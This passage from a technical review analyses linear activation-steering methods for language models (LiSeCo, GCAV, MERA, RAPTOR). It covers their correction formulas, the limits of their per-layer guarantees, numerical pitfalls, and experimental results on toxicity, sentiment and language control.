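1. Compute the activation x at the last position from the output of the previous layer, including any correction made there.
2. If the layer is not a controlled one, continue to the next layer.
3. Compute the logit w·x + b using that layer's probe.
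4. If the logit is above c_max or below c_min, add the correction for that limit to x. Otherwise leave x unchanged.
5. Pass x to the next layer, or to the prediction head after the last one.

Cheng and Amo Alonso call the correction's overhead negligible, and the operation count supports this. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, computing the logit and applying the correction each take about 8,000 additions and multiplications. Each layer of an 8-billion-parameter model has roughly 200 million weights, and each use of a weight takes one multiplication and one addition. The correction therefore adds about one part in 25,000 to a layer's arithmetic. The actual delay may be larger, since a graphics card also takes time to start each small operation.

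The probes also use little memory. Those for 24 such layers take up less than half a megabyte, far less than the gains that Activation-LQR stores. Most of the work comes before generation. Cheng and Amo Alonso needed a few hours to extract activations for each model and dataset, and about two minutes per layer to train the probes.

### The same formula in GCAV, MERA and RAPTOR

At least three other methods use this correction. They differ from LiSeCo mainly in what the probe predicts and where they apply the shift.

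GCAV (Generation with Concept Activation Vectors) comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*. It scales the probe's weights to a unit vector v = w/‖w‖ and looks for the smallest strength ε that satisfies the limit:

ε = (c − b − w·x)/‖w‖ if the score exceeds p, and 0 otherwise

GCAV's shift εv equals LiSeCo's θ. GCAV fixes the direction v and minimises only the strength ε, but by Cauchy–Schwarz a search over all directions would give the same result. To add a concept instead of removing it, GCAV applies the formula when the score is below a minimum.

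GCAV trains its probes on contrasting prompts, for example 100 pairs. Half of the prompts are meant to produce text with the concept, and the other half text without it. In one variant, the label depends only on the type of prompt. In another, Zhang and colleagues keep only the prompts whose responses turned out as intended, which ties the probe more closely to the model's output. They choose which layers to correct based on the probes' accuracy on test data.

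MERA (Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention) applies the formula to mistakes instead of toxicity. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, train a linear regression probe to predict the model's error on a task with known answers, defined as 1 minus the probability the model gives to the correct label. The score has no sigmoid, so the threshold α needs no conversion:

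θ = ((α − w·x)/‖w‖²) w if w·x > α, and 0 otherwise

MERA corrects every layer and every token position, not only the last position. It chooses α by measuring performance on separate data. Hedström and colleagues name the first version of LiSeCo as the work most similar to theirs.

Implementing MERA correctly requires the formula above, because the shortened version in the paper's equation 7 uses a maximum where it should use a minimum. It gives the multiplier of w as max(0, (α − w·x)/‖w‖²). When the predicted error is too high, the fraction is negative, so the method as printed does nothing. When the predicted error is low, the fraction is positive, so the method raises it. Equation 8, for probes with a sigmoid, has the same error and also subtracts the probe score instead of w·x. The correct multiplier there is min(0, (logit(α) − w·x)/‖w‖²).

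Hedström and colleagues also extend the method to non-linear probes. They approximate the probe near x by a linear function and use its gradient in place of w in the same formula. The correction is only as accurate as this approximation, which can be very poor for a logistic probe. At x = (1, 0) in the worked example, the sigmoid is nearly flat, so extending its slope in a straight line down to 0.1 gives a correction of length 3.77 instead of 1.04, and the logit falls to −15.9. Converting the limit to a logit first avoids this error.

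*RAPTOR* (Ridge-Adaptive Logistic Probe), by Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), takes its correction rule from GCAV and concentrates on training a better probe. It adds a penalty on ‖w‖² to the training loss and chooses the penalty's strength by accuracy on held-out data. It uses the penalty because a hyperplane can often separate the training activations perfectly, and a logistic probe without a penalty then has no finite solution, as larger weights always lower the loss. The size of the weights also affects the correction. Doubling w in the worked example leaves the 0.5 boundary where it was but shortens the correction for p = 0.1 from 1.04 to 0.82.

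Before training, RAPTOR standardises the activations: it subtracts the mean μ_j from each number and divides the result by the standard deviation s_j. The weights must then go back to the original units before the correction formula uses them:

w_j (original) = w_j (standardised)/s_j

b (original) = b (standardised) − w (original)·μ

Without this conversion, the formula would return the shortest shift in standardised units, which is generally not the shortest in the activation's own units.

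In RAPTOR's steering tests, Gao and colleagues push the probe score to extreme targets, 0.0001 to remove a concept and 0.9999 to add one (logits of −9.2 and 9.2). The median shift length ranged from 3.6 to 12.4 across tasks, and the longest shift was 249. They steer a fixed set of intermediate layers and, in some runs, skip any layer whose probe accuracy is below a set threshold.

| Method | What the probe predicts | Where it corrects | Target |
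|---|---|---|---|
| LiSeCo | A scorer's rating of the text, or its language | Last position, usually from layer 8 onwards | A range set by the user, such as 0 to 0.005 |
| GCAV | Whether the prompt leads to text with the concept | Layers with accurate probes | A probability set by the user |
| MERA | The model's error on a labelled task | All layers and positions | A predicted error chosen on separate data |
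| RAPTOR | A human label, such as sarcastic or hateful | Intermediate layers, sometimes only those with accurate probes | 0.0001 or 0.9999 |

RAPTOR's appendix also gives a more general rule for moving along a direction v that is not parallel to w. The shift is ((c − b − w·x)/(w·v)) v. It reaches the same limit, but its length is the shortest correction's length divided by the cosine of the angle between the lines along v and w. In the worked example, this cosine is 0.6 when only the first number changes, so the shift was 1.73 instead of 1.04.

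### Several probes at once

A user may want to limit toxicity and negative sentiment together. With k probes, each with its own weights w_i and excess g_i, the problem is

minimise ‖θ‖² subject to w_i·θ ≤ −g_i for every i from 1 to k

With several probes, finding the smallest correction is a quadratic programme, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Unlike the one-probe case, it has no single formula for the solution, because the nearest permitted point may lie on one boundary or where several meet, and the solver has to determine which.

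Adding the separate corrections together does not solve it. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and both logits are 1 above their limits:

| Approach | Shift | Length | Fall in first logit | Fall in second logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add both separate corrections | (−1.6, −0.8) | 1.79 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Correct for the first probe, then the second | (−1.24, −0.32) | 1.28 | 1.24 | 1 |
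| Solve for both together | (−1, −0.5) | 1.12 | 1 | 1 |

If the probes' weight vectors point in partly the same direction, each correction also lowers the other probe's logit, so adding the two corrections changes the activation more than necessary. If the vectors point in partly opposite directions, the second correction can push the first logit back above its limit.

By the KKT conditions, the solution to the quadratic programme is a linear combination of the probes' weight vectors, so the solver needs to find only k multipliers rather than 4,096 separate numbers. For three probes, a program could try each of the eight possible sets of active limits and solve at most three linear equations for each. A solution always exists if the weight vectors are linearly independent. Otherwise the limits may be incompatible, as when two probes have opposite weights and both scores must fall by a large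 amount. Cheng and Amo Alonso leave joint constraints to future work.

GCAV also handles several concepts, but with a different objective. Its shift has the form ε₁v₁ + … + ε_kv_k, where each v_i is a probe's unit vector, and it minimises the sum of the absolute strengths, |ε₁| + … + |ε_k|. This is equivalent to a linear programme, although Zhang and colleagues solve it with SLSQP, a general-purpose optimiser. The resulting shift is the same as the quadratic programme's for two non-parallel probes, but can differ for three or more.

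For example, take the unit vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.53). Suppose the first two logits are 1 above their limits and the third is well below its limit. The shortest shift is (−1, −1, 0), which has length 1.41 and total strength 2. Under GCAV's objective, a push of strength 1.67 along the third vector alone is better. This satisfies both limits with less total strength, but the shift is longer, at 1.67, and follows the one concept that needed no correction. Zhang and colleagues tested control of three concepts (sentiment, formality and sport as a topic), so their shifts may have been longer than necessary.

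## What the per-layer guarantee says and what it assumes

LiSeCo's guarantee follows from the derivation of the correction. At each controlled layer and each token position where the program applies the correction, the corrected activation's probe score is within the user's limits. The theorem also shows that no shorter correction would achieve this. It covers only a single probe score, not the next token or the finished text.

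### Any probe gets the same guarantee

The proof's only assumption about the probe's weights w is that they are not all zero. The formula brings every activation into the half-space that the weights define, so the guarantee holds for 4,096 random weights or a probe trained on shuffled labels exactly as it does for the best toxicity probe. If someone swapped the labels "toxic" and "non-toxic" by mistake, the guarantee would still hold, but the corrections would push activations towards the toxic side.

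A random probe would do little to reduce toxicity. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically about 1/64 in magnitude. If the model represents toxicity as a direction, a correction of length 1 along the random probe's w would move the activation about 0.016 along the toxicity direction, and is as likely to move it towards toxicity as away from it.

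Any safety LiSeCo provides therefore depends on the probe. Cheng and Amo Alonso acknowledge that the intervention is only as good as the probes, which are only as good as their training data. They also write that the guarantees hold in-distribution, meaning on text that resembles the training data. The theorem holds for every activation, so the probe's score stays in range even on unfamiliar text, but it may no longer measure toxicity there.

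### Conditions on the probe and the arithmetic

The function that turns the weighted sum into a score must be strictly monotonic, like the sigmoid. A function with a flat stretch does not qualify, because it gives many weighted sums the same score.

The program must also invert the function correctly. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) adapts LiSeCo to choose the language of the output. Its printed formula uses ln(1/p − 1), which has the opposite sign from the correct term, ln(p/(1−p)). In the worked example with w = (3, 4), this error would give the corrected activation a score of 0.9 instead of 0.1.

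They define their probe with a softmax, which divides the probability among several languages, and then reduce the control problem to two languages. With two classes, a softmax probe is equivalent to a logistic probe whose w is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. With three or more, each probability depends on several weighted sums, so the boundary is curved and the one-line formula no longer applies.

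The threshold must lie strictly between 0 and 1, but rounding can break this requirement when the threshold is very strict. For most of their models, Michaelov and colleagues got the best results from LiSeCo with a threshold 10⁻⁸ away from 0 or 1. If a program stored 1 − 10⁻⁸ as a 32-bit floating-point number, it would round to exactly 1, whose logit is infinite. Storing the threshold as a logit, about 18.4, avoids the problem.

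The proof also treats all numbers as exact. The correction puts an unsafe activation exactly on the boundary, so even a tiny error can make it unsafe again. In the worked example, rounding the corrected activation to two decimals gives (0.38, −0.83). This changes its logit from −2.197 to −2.18 and raises its score to 0.102, above the limit of 0.1.

Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%. This can erase part of the correction. The smallest median shift in RAPTOR's tests had a length of 3.6, or about 0.056 per number if spread evenly over 4,096 numbers. Near 20, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart, so subtracting 0.056 from 20 rounds back to 20.

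A small safety margin solves this. If rounding changes each number by at most a fraction u, it changes the logit by at most

u × (|w₁x₁| + |w₂x₂| + … )

where the x values are those of the corrected activation. The program can compute the correction in higher precision, aim for a logit that is lower by this amount, and round once at the end. The score then stays within the original limit, and the correction is longer only by the margin divided by ‖w‖. This is impossible if the upper and lower limits are equal, because there is no room for a margin. Cheng and Amo Alonso leave the analysis of such errors to future work.

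### The next layer can leave its own half-space

After the correction at layer 12, layer 13 adds its own output to the running sum, and a different probe scores the result. Suppose the worked example describes layer 12, and the probe at layer 13 has the weights (4, 3). Even if layer 13 added nothing, its probe would give the corrected activation a score of 0.27. LiSeCo would have to shift the activation by another 0.24 to bring the score down to 0.1.

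Control engineers call a set invariant if a system that starts inside it stays inside it. For LiSeCo, the equivalent property would be that each layer maps the safe half-space before it into the safe half-space after it. The theorem does not establish this. The model's own computation may move the activation out of the safe half-space at every layer, and LiSeCo moves it back each time.

In robotics this would be a serious weakness. Motors have limited force, so a robot that strays too far may reach a state from which no available action restores safety. LiSeCo does not have this problem because its corrections have no maximum length, and some finite shift always reaches the half-space. Capping the length would remove the guarantee. The guarantee also does not cover layers that the user chooses not to control.

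The tracking-error bound for Activation-LQR accounts for what happens between layers. Skifstad and colleagues use it to derive a second bound, which limits the gap between an activation's feature strength and its target. As stated, the second bound holds only if the average benign activation is on the target, because it omits any constant distance between the two. Both bounds describe a single pass through the layers. For simplicity, Skifstad and colleagues leave token-by-token generation out of the planning, but suggest treating the random choice of tokens as a disturbance.

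### Attention still reads uncorrected positions

LiSeCo corrects only the last position, so in a 5,000-token prompt the other 4,999 positions pass through every layer uncorrected. Their activations may be far outside the safe half-space, and attention in each later layer can copy information from them into the last position. The next correction removes only as much of that information as needed to keep the last position's activation in the safe half-space.

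LiSeCo does correct the positions of newly generated tokens, because each is the last position when the model computes it. Programs normally store the results for use in computing later tokens, so by the end of a 100-token reply to that prompt, attention can draw on about 100 corrected positions, or 2% of the total. A program that recomputed the whole text for each new token and corrected only the last position would lose its earlier corrections.

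Skifstad and colleagues first write each layer as a function of the activations at all positions, then treat it as a function of the last position alone, since that is the only one they steer. This is valid for a single pass, because earlier positions cannot depend on later ones and so act as constants. But those constants change with every prompt, so the same activation at the last position can lead to different next tokens after different prompts, even though its probe score stays the same. The last layer is an exception, because no attention follows it before the prediction head.

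Correcting every position, as MERA does, would bring each position's probe score into range, but it would not control how attention combines the positions. Cheng and Amo Alonso observed that LiSeCo worked less well on prompts that already had the unwanted property, and they recommend it as a preventive measure. The uncorrected positions may partly explain the weaker results on those prompts.

### What would carry the guarantee over to the text

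In Lemma C.1 of their appendix, Cheng and Amo Alonso give a condition under which controlling the activations would also control the output. Write f_t for the probe score at layer t, F_t for everything the model computes after that layer, and a for the scorer that rates the result. The condition is

f_t(x) = a(F_t(x)) for every possible activation x

The guarantee assumes that the probe's score for an activation equals the rating of the output that the rest of the model produces from it. If so, a corrected activation with a probe score of at most p leads to an output with a rating of at most p.

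The lemma's stated conclusion is stronger, namely that the ratings of the outputs fill the whole allowed range. This does not follow for LiSeCo. It would require the next layer to receive every activation in the safe half-space, but LiSeCo ensures only that the next layer receives no activations from outside it. If all the original activations were unsafe, for instance, all the corrected ones would be on the boundary and every output would have a rating of exactly p. The range from 0 to p also includes 0, which a logistic score never reaches. The condition does ensure that every rating is within the allowed range, which is enough for a user who wants to avoid toxic text.

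Cheng and Amo Alonso call these assumptions strong and say that they rarely hold in practice. The condition seems unlikely to hold for a linear probe on a transformer. The probe's score depends only on w·x, so an activation with 4,096 numbers can move in 4,095 independent directions perpendicular to w without changing the score. Under the lemma's condition, none of those movements could change the output's rating, however large. But the activation also determines the topic, grammar and wording of what comes next, and the scorer rates the wording.

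If the program always picks the most probable token, the condition cannot be met. After a given text, Llama-3-8B can add any of about 128,000 tokens, so the scorer can return at most that many different ratings, while a logistic probe takes every value between 0 and 1. Random sampling removes this objection if a(F_t(x)) stands for the average rating over all possible next tokens, but a second objection applies at the last layer. Llama, Gemma and Mistral rescale the final activation to a standard size before the prediction head. Doubling the activation therefore hardly changes the output, but it doubles w·x and so changes the probe score.

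The training does not aim at this condition either, because the probe learns to predict the rating of the text the model has just read, while the lemma concerns the rating of what the model writes next. The two ratings are related, since toxic text often leads to more toxic text, but a model that has just read an insult may go on to condemn it.

If the condition held at two successive controlled layers, the second probe would always return the same score as the first, so LiSeCo would never need to correct the same position again at the second layer, which is easy to check. Each such correction is therefore evidence that the condition failed at one of the two layers. In an exploratory test on Llama 3.2 1B, Michaelov and colleagues found that LiSeCo worked much better when they applied it at many layers than at a single one, which should not happen if the condition holds.

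A weaker assumption than the lemma's is enough for safety. If the output's rating exceeds the probe score by at most ε for every activation that LiSeCo passes on, then the rating is at most p + ε. This assumption allows the probe to overestimate toxicity and places no condition on activations that the model never produces. But it is still an assumption about the rest of the network, and it does not follow from the geometry of the correction.

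### One forward pass is not a text

In the lemma, the output comes from one forward pass, which is enough to choose one token, but the scorer rates finished text. Its rating of a 100-token reply also depends on the 99 further choices, and individually harmless words can combine into an insult.

For the guarantee to cover the whole reply, the probe score at the first token would have to equal the average rating of all the replies that could follow, including the effects of LiSeCo's corrections to later tokens. The right probe would therefore depend on the corrections, which depend on the probe. LiSeCo avoids this circularity by training its probes on existing texts, so the probes do not predict how the corrected model will continue.

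Suppose someone did find such a probe and set p = 0.005. The average rating of the replies would then be at most 0.005. Since ratings are never negative, Markov's inequality implies that at most 1% of the replies could have a rating of 0.5 or more. This would be a probabilistic guarantee about the text, whereas LiSeCo's theorem gives a deterministic guarantee about the probe score only.

### A counterexample in two dimensions

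Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. x₁ measures how toxic the text has been so far, and x₂ measures how toxic the next words will be. In ordinary text the two are nearly equal. A probe trained on ratings of existing text learns the weights w = (2, 0), with b = 0, and classifies that text perfectly.

Take x = (1.5, 1.5) and p = 0.1. The logit is 3, so the probe score is 0.953. The shortest correction is about (−2.60, 0), which moves the activation to (−1.10, 1.5) and brings the probe score to exactly 0.1. What happens to the output depends on how the later layers use the two numbers:

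| Logit of the output's rating | Rating before correction | Rating after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 0.953 | 0.100 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.953 | 0.599 |
| 2x₂ | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| 3x₂ − x₁ | 0.953 | 0.996 |

All four versions agree with the probe whenever x₁ = x₂, but only 2x₁ meets the lemma's condition. If the later layers use x₁ + x₂, a stricter threshold helps, and setting p to 0.0006 would lower this output's rating to 0.1. But an activation with x₂ = 3 would need p = 0.00003, and because x₂ has no upper limit, no single threshold is strict enough for every activation. If the later layers use only x₂, changing the threshold has no effect. If they use 3x₂ − x₁, a stricter threshold makes the output more toxic.

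We can't tell these cases apart from the probe's accuracy on ordinary text, because they differ only after the correction separates x₁ and x₂. The example also doesn't depend on non-linearity in the later layers, since all four logits are weighted sums.

Michaelov and colleagues describe the same problem for languages. They formally assume that a model writes in a given language if and only if its activation is in that language's region. One requirement for their method is a "guaranteed language transition", in which the activation is in the right region and the continuation is in the right language. The theorem proves that the activation is in the right region, but whether the continuation is in the right language depends on the assumption. They point out that a classifier can separate two languages accurately without identifying the regions that cause the model to write in them.

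They think the guarantee could help diagnose why steering fails. A fixed steering vector may fail because the push was too weak. After a LiSeCo correction, the activation is known to be on the chosen side of the boundary, so a failure suggests that the boundary may be wrong. For example, they suspect the classifier in the case of EuroLLM, which LiSeCo could steer into English but mostly not into other languages. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because attention still uses the uncorrected part of the prompt.

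Michaelov and colleagues also rely on the other half of the theorem, that the correction is the shortest possible. They cite the semantic hub hypothesis, which holds that a sentence's activation is closer to that of its translation than to that of an unrelated sentence in the other language. They infer that moving an activation to the nearest point in the target region preserves the sentence's meaning. The hypothesis does not establish this, because it compares the activations of real sentences, and the nearest point in a half-space is on its boundary and need not be the activation of any sentence. In the two-dimensional example, no ordinary text produces an activation near (−1.10, 1.5).

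### How the published claim has changed

LiSeCo's abstract describes the guarantee differently across versions. In the 2024 workshop abstract, Cheng and colleagues called the intervention "guaranteed (in-probability) to steer trajectories away" from regions with undesired meanings. A 2025 abstract applied the claim to the text itself, calling the intervention "guaranteed (in probability) to steer the output". The current abstract limits the guarantee to activations, and the new title drops the phrase "performative guarantees".

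The change is an improvement. A guarantee about the output would need something like the lemma's condition. Also, "in probability" suggests a random event with a stated chance of failure, and the theorem includes no such event. The phrase may have referred to the limit on the probe's probability.

The current abstract says the region "corresponds to allowed semantics", which is an assumption about the probe. The paper's discussion section describes LiSeCo as guaranteed to stay within permitted regions, although an activation may leave them between corrections. Cheng and Amo Alonso are more careful about the output text, presenting the corrections' effect on it as a hypothesis and testing it by experiment.

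## What happened to activations and to text in experiments

In Cheng and Amo Alonso's experiments, LiSeCo brought the probe scores into the requested range for every model and task. The text also moved in the intended direction, but the user had nearly full control only in the language task. For toxicity and negative sentiment, some unwanted texts remained even at the most extreme settings.

### Models, data and test prompts

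The experiments used three base models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and the smaller Gemma-2-2b. Each model got its own probes for each task:

| | Toxicity | Sentiment | English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation texts | 30,000 online comments from Jigsaw | 30,000 tweets and film, business and product reviews | 2,010 parallel sentences |
| Labels | Ratings from a toxicity classifier | Ratings from a sentiment classifier | The sentence's actual language |
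| Probe accuracy in the middle layers | About 90% | Above 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Test prompts | Llama 186, Gemma 160, Mistral 180 | 500 per model | 200 per model |

Cheng and Amo Alonso trained the probes on 80% of the texts and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy rose through the early layers and levelled off between layers 8 and 15, so they applied corrections from layer 8 onwards. On Llama, toxicity probes trained on 250 comments were only slightly less accurate than those trained on 24,000.

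The test prompts were the first ten words of sentences from the same datasets. For toxicity and sentiment, Cheng and Amo Alonso dropped prompts that were already toxic or negative, then had each model continue the remaining prompts once without control. They kept equal numbers of prompts that led to unwanted and to acceptable continuations. The toxicity sets are small because the models seldom produced toxic text. The language set had 100 English and 100 Spanish prompts.

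Continuations were at most 100 tokens long. At each step, the program sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 30% of the probability, and it penalised repetition.

This selection leaves out prompts that are already toxic, which are the hardest case. It also makes any method look slightly better than it is when compared with the original continuations. A prompt joined the "would-be toxic" half because one randomly sampled continuation was toxic, and a second sample would sometimes be less toxic even without steering. The cautious sampling limits this effect, and it doesn't affect comparisons between thresholds because they all use the same prompts.

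### Exact control of scores, partial control of text

To test control of the activations, Cheng and Amo Alonso set narrow target bands for the probe score, from 0.01 ± 0.01 up to 0.99 ± 0.01. The corrected activations scored within the band for all three models on all three tasks. The formula guarantees this outcome, apart from rounding error, so the experiment mainly confirms that the code works.

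Cheng and Amo Alonso counted a finished text as toxic or negative if the classifier rated it above 0.5. Lower bands consistently produced a smaller share of unwanted texts. For language, moving the band took the output through the whole range between English and Spanish. The range was narrower for sentiment and narrowest for toxicity. Cheng and Amo Alonso plot these shares but don't tabulate them. They describe the relation between band and share as monotonic but not one-to-one, so a band around 0.01 does not mean that 1% of the texts are toxic.

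A user worried about toxicity would set just an upper limit, but only the lowest band, from 0 to 0.02, works that way. A band of 0.49 to 0.51 lowers high scores but also raises low ones, so part of the trend comes from making harmless continuations more toxic.

Cheng and Amo Alonso call the change at the extreme bands significant because its error bars, which show one standard error, do not overlap those of the uncontrolled text. This is a weak criterion, because for two independent samples with equal standard errors, bars that only just fail to overlap correspond to a p-value of about 0.16. The same trend in three models and three tasks is better evidence.

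Probe accuracy did not predict how much steering would change the text. The toxicity probes were more accurate than the sentiment probes, yet they gave less control. Cheng and Amo Alonso point out that the near-binary toxicity labels cannot explain this, because the language labels were also binary and control was strongest for language. They conclude that a model may represent a property in a way that a linear probe can read but a linear shift cannot fully control. In robot models, however, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) found a strong correlation between linear separability and steerability, using a different controller (*Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*).

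In one example from the toxicity set, the prompt was about a weekly selection of unbelievable stories. Without control, Mistral continued with tales of "climbing stupidity". A limit of 0.1 left that phrase unchanged, while a limit of 0.01 changed it to "climbing weirdness and hubris". Without control, Gemma wrote about a teacher charged with sexual assault. With a limit of 0.01, it wrote about a man who stole a cow and tried to sell it as his pet dog.

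### Comparison with other methods

For the main comparison, Cheng and Amo Alonso set the allowed range to 0–0.005 and looked at the prompts that had led to unwanted text. They compared LiSeCo with three alternatives:

- instruction-tuned versions of the models, with a prompt asking for harmless and positive text, or for Spanish
- Activation Addition (ActAdd), which adds a fixed vector computed from a pair of words such as "toxicity" and "kindness"
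- Linear-AcT

LiSeCo and Linear-AcT reduced negativity the most in the sentiment experiments. In the language experiments, LiSeCo switched languages almost perfectly and had the lowest perplexity of any steering method. On toxicity, it was competitive but not clearly ahead of the other methods. The perplexity of its text, measured with Qwen-2.5-3B, stayed close to that of the uncontrolled text on all three tasks.

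The toxicity comparison uses only 80 to 93 prompts per model that would otherwise lead to toxic text. If a method leaves 20% of those texts toxic, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so small differences between methods could be due to chance.

ActAdd was also a weak baseline here, so Linear-AcT is the more informative comparison. Cheng and Amo Alonso report that every ActAdd strength of 1 or more produced strings of repeated tokens, yet the best setting they found used a strength of 1. For sentiment, their appendix lists "optimism" as the source and "despair" as the target. If the code used that order, ActAdd was steering towards negative text.

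LiSeCo did better on prompts whose continuations were already acceptable. It kept them about as safe and natural as before, whereas the instruction prompt, ActAdd and, to a lesser extent, Linear-AcT made them less natural. Cheng and Amo Alonso attribute this to LiSeCo not intervening when a generation is already safe. At a limit of 0.005, that explanation is only partly right, because a text rated 0.02 counts as safe but LiSeCo still corrects an activation with a probe score of 0.02. Some of the benefit may come from LiSeCo making small corrections to safe generations.

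LiSeCo had a weaker effect on prompts that already had the unwanted property, as every English prompt did in the language task. Llama and Mistral usually switched to Spanish straight after the prompt, but Gemma took several tokens to switch. Asked to continue a sentence about flights, it wrote a full clause in English and then switched halfway through a phrase, producing "take a vuelo de avión". In a toxicity filter, a delay of a few tokens could let an insult through.

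### Which layers to correct

Cheng and Amo Alonso tested the choice of layers on the language task. The table gives the average probability of Spanish according to the language classifier, followed by perplexity:

| Corrected layers | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2b | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.437 / 10.6 | 0.456 / 10.2 | 0.467 / 16.2 |
| Middle only | 0.783 / 9.0 | 0.456 / 11.1 | 0.574 / 8.6 |
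| Last only | 0.400 / 8.6 | 0.446 / 10.6 | 0.416 / 7.8 |
| All before layer 8 | 0.803 / 14.1 | 0.456 / 10.7 | 0.763 / 19.5 |
| Layer 8 onwards | 0.987 / 11.0 | 0.919 / 10.6 | 0.988 / 11.8 |
| All | 0.987 / 21.5 | 0.964 / 10.4 | 0.975 / 41.8 |

Correcting from layer 8 onwards gave the best balance for Llama and Mistral. Their score of 0.987 is close to the highest the classifier gives, and the standard error is only 0.0004, so practically every text scored nearly the same. Gemma did slightly better with corrections at all layers.

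The table has no row for uncontrolled text, which makes the low values hard to interpret. The standard errors imply about 100 texts per entry. If half of them began with Spanish prompts, a correction with no effect would score a little under 0.5. Gemma scores 0.446–0.456 in four of the six rows, so those corrections may have had no effect.

Correcting only the last layer gave the lowest score in all three models. More than half of the probability remained on other languages, even though the guarantee applies immediately before the prediction head and no later layer can undo the correction. Satisfying the probe at the last layer is evidently not enough to change the language. The shift seems to need further layers to turn it into a different choice of words.

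### The same classifier labels and grades

For toxicity and sentiment, the classifier that labelled the probes' training texts also graded the output. Cheng and Amo Alonso did this deliberately, and it is the right choice for their purpose, which was to find out whether controlling the activations also controls the score that the probes had learned to predict.

Scoring the output with the same classifier that labeled the probe's training data is a poor test of whether the text is less toxic, because any blind spot in the classifier affects every stage. If the classifier labels veiled insults as safe, the probe learns to give them low scores, LiSeCo does not correct them, and the classifier then rates the output as safe. Measured toxicity could fall while the model switched from open insults to veiled ones. If the classifier instead rates harmless mentions of a religion as toxic, LiSeCo will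 suppress them and the evaluation will count this as a drop in toxicity.

The toxicity experiment takes its probe texts and test prompts from Jigsaw comments, which were also used to train the classifier. Grading by people, or by a classifier with different training data, would reveal some of these errors. The language task is less exposed to them because its training labels are the actual languages and the classifier only grades the result.

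### GCAV on toxic prompts

Zhang and colleagues tested GCAV, which uses the same correction formula, on the kind of prompt that the LiSeCo toxicity test left out. They took the 1,000 most toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and another 1,000 at random. They scored the results with Perspective API, an online service that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. Unlike GCAV-Input, GCAV-Output filters its training prompts by the model's responses.

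| Average toxicity | Unsteered | ActAdd | GCAV-Input | GCAV-Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat, toxic prompts | 0.181 | 0.162 | 0.123 | 0.088 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, random prompts | 0.096 | 0.085 | 0.067 | 0.062 |
| Llama-2-7b, toxic prompts | 0.415 | 0.403 | 0.349 | 0.396 |
| Llama-2-7b, random prompts | 0.112 | 0.106 | 0.101 | 0.100 |

On toxic prompts, GCAV-Output halved the chat model's toxicity but reduced the base model's by only 4%, while GCAV-Input reduced the base model's by 16%. The base model follows instructions poorly, so asking it for toxic and harmless text may have produced training examples that differed too little. A user could not have known in advance which variant to choose.

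The base model was also the most toxic before steering, and after steering it was still far more toxic than the unsteered chat model. Most of the measured toxicity remained even though the formula puts the probe score exactly on target.

A competing method, which adjusts token probabilities directly, lowered the base model's toxicity to 0.214. Zhang and colleagues excluded it because its perplexity was 174 and many of its replies were fragments such as "Me too", which are non-toxic but not useful.

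GCAV's results on sentiment were closer to those of ordinary prompting. The task was to continue 1,000 negative film reviews in a positive tone. On the chat model, GCAV-Output succeeded with 55.7% of the reviews and a plain instruction succeeded with 52.8%. The plain instruction had a lower perplexity, 2.7 compared with 5.1. On the base model, the success rates were 48.3% for GCAV-Output and 47.8% for the plain instruction.

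Zhang and colleagues also steered each of six groups of neighbouring layers separately. Success peaked just after layer 10 and then declined, roughly in line with the probes' accuracy. This agrees with LiSeCo's poor results at the first and last layers, though Zhang and colleagues did not report a run that combined all the later layers.

### RAPTOR's success rate

Gao and colleagues report that steering with RAPTOR succeeded 100% of the time on all four datasets, both towards and away from each concept. They counted steering as successful if the probe score reached its extreme target, which the correction formula ensures, so the success rate doesn't measure the effect on the text.

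Between 54% and 83% of the activations needed a correction, and the rest had already reached the target. The corrections varied greatly in size. On CounterFact, a dataset of true and false factual statements, the median shift away from the concept had a length of 10.5, but one in ten was longer than 66. Extreme targets evidently require some very large corrections, even though each one is the shortest possible for its probe.

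Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the target does not ensure good text, so they also had a language model blindly evaluate the outputs for 100 neutral prompts about films, each run with three random seeds. Text steered with RAPTOR conveyed the target sentiment more strongly than text steered with Gaussian Concept Subspace (GCS), another way of estimating a direction, and was comparable in quality and naturalness. Both methods set the strength with GCAV's formula, so the comparison is between their probes. It includes only the cases in which both methods produced valid text and does not show how often steering broke the output.

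### Switching languages in eight models

Michaelov and colleagues give the most demanding evaluation of LiSeCo's text. They steered eight models between English, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese, using XStoryCloze, a set of short stories that each have a right and a wrong ending in several languages. A continuation had to pass three tests:

1. A classifier must identify the text as being in the target language.
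2. The text's embedding, a vector that summarises its meaning, must be closer to that of the right ending than to that of the wrong one.
3. Its log-perplexity must be no more than two standard deviations above the average for unsteered text in that language.

Requiring all three prevents a method from scoring well with fluent text on the wrong subject or with a string of Spanish words. The second test is lenient because an ending unrelated to the story would pass about half the time by chance.

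For the third test, they measured perplexity with a simple model based on counts of short word sequences. Neural language models tend to repeat themselves, so they can assign low perplexity to repetitive text. Cheng and Amo Alonso's perplexities come from a neural model and may have this flaw. In their example with the weekly stories, the statement that a football player was banned for life for biting an opponent appears three times in the uncontrolled Llama text.

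LiSeCo performed at least as well as a mean-difference vector for most of the eight models, though the results varied considerably between models and language pairs. LiSeCo also needed much less tuning. Michaelov and colleagues tried it both with one setting for all models and with a separate setting for each. They applied LiSeCo at several layers and the mean difference at only one, so some of LiSeCo's advantage may come from intervening at more layers rather than from its threshold.

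### From text to robots

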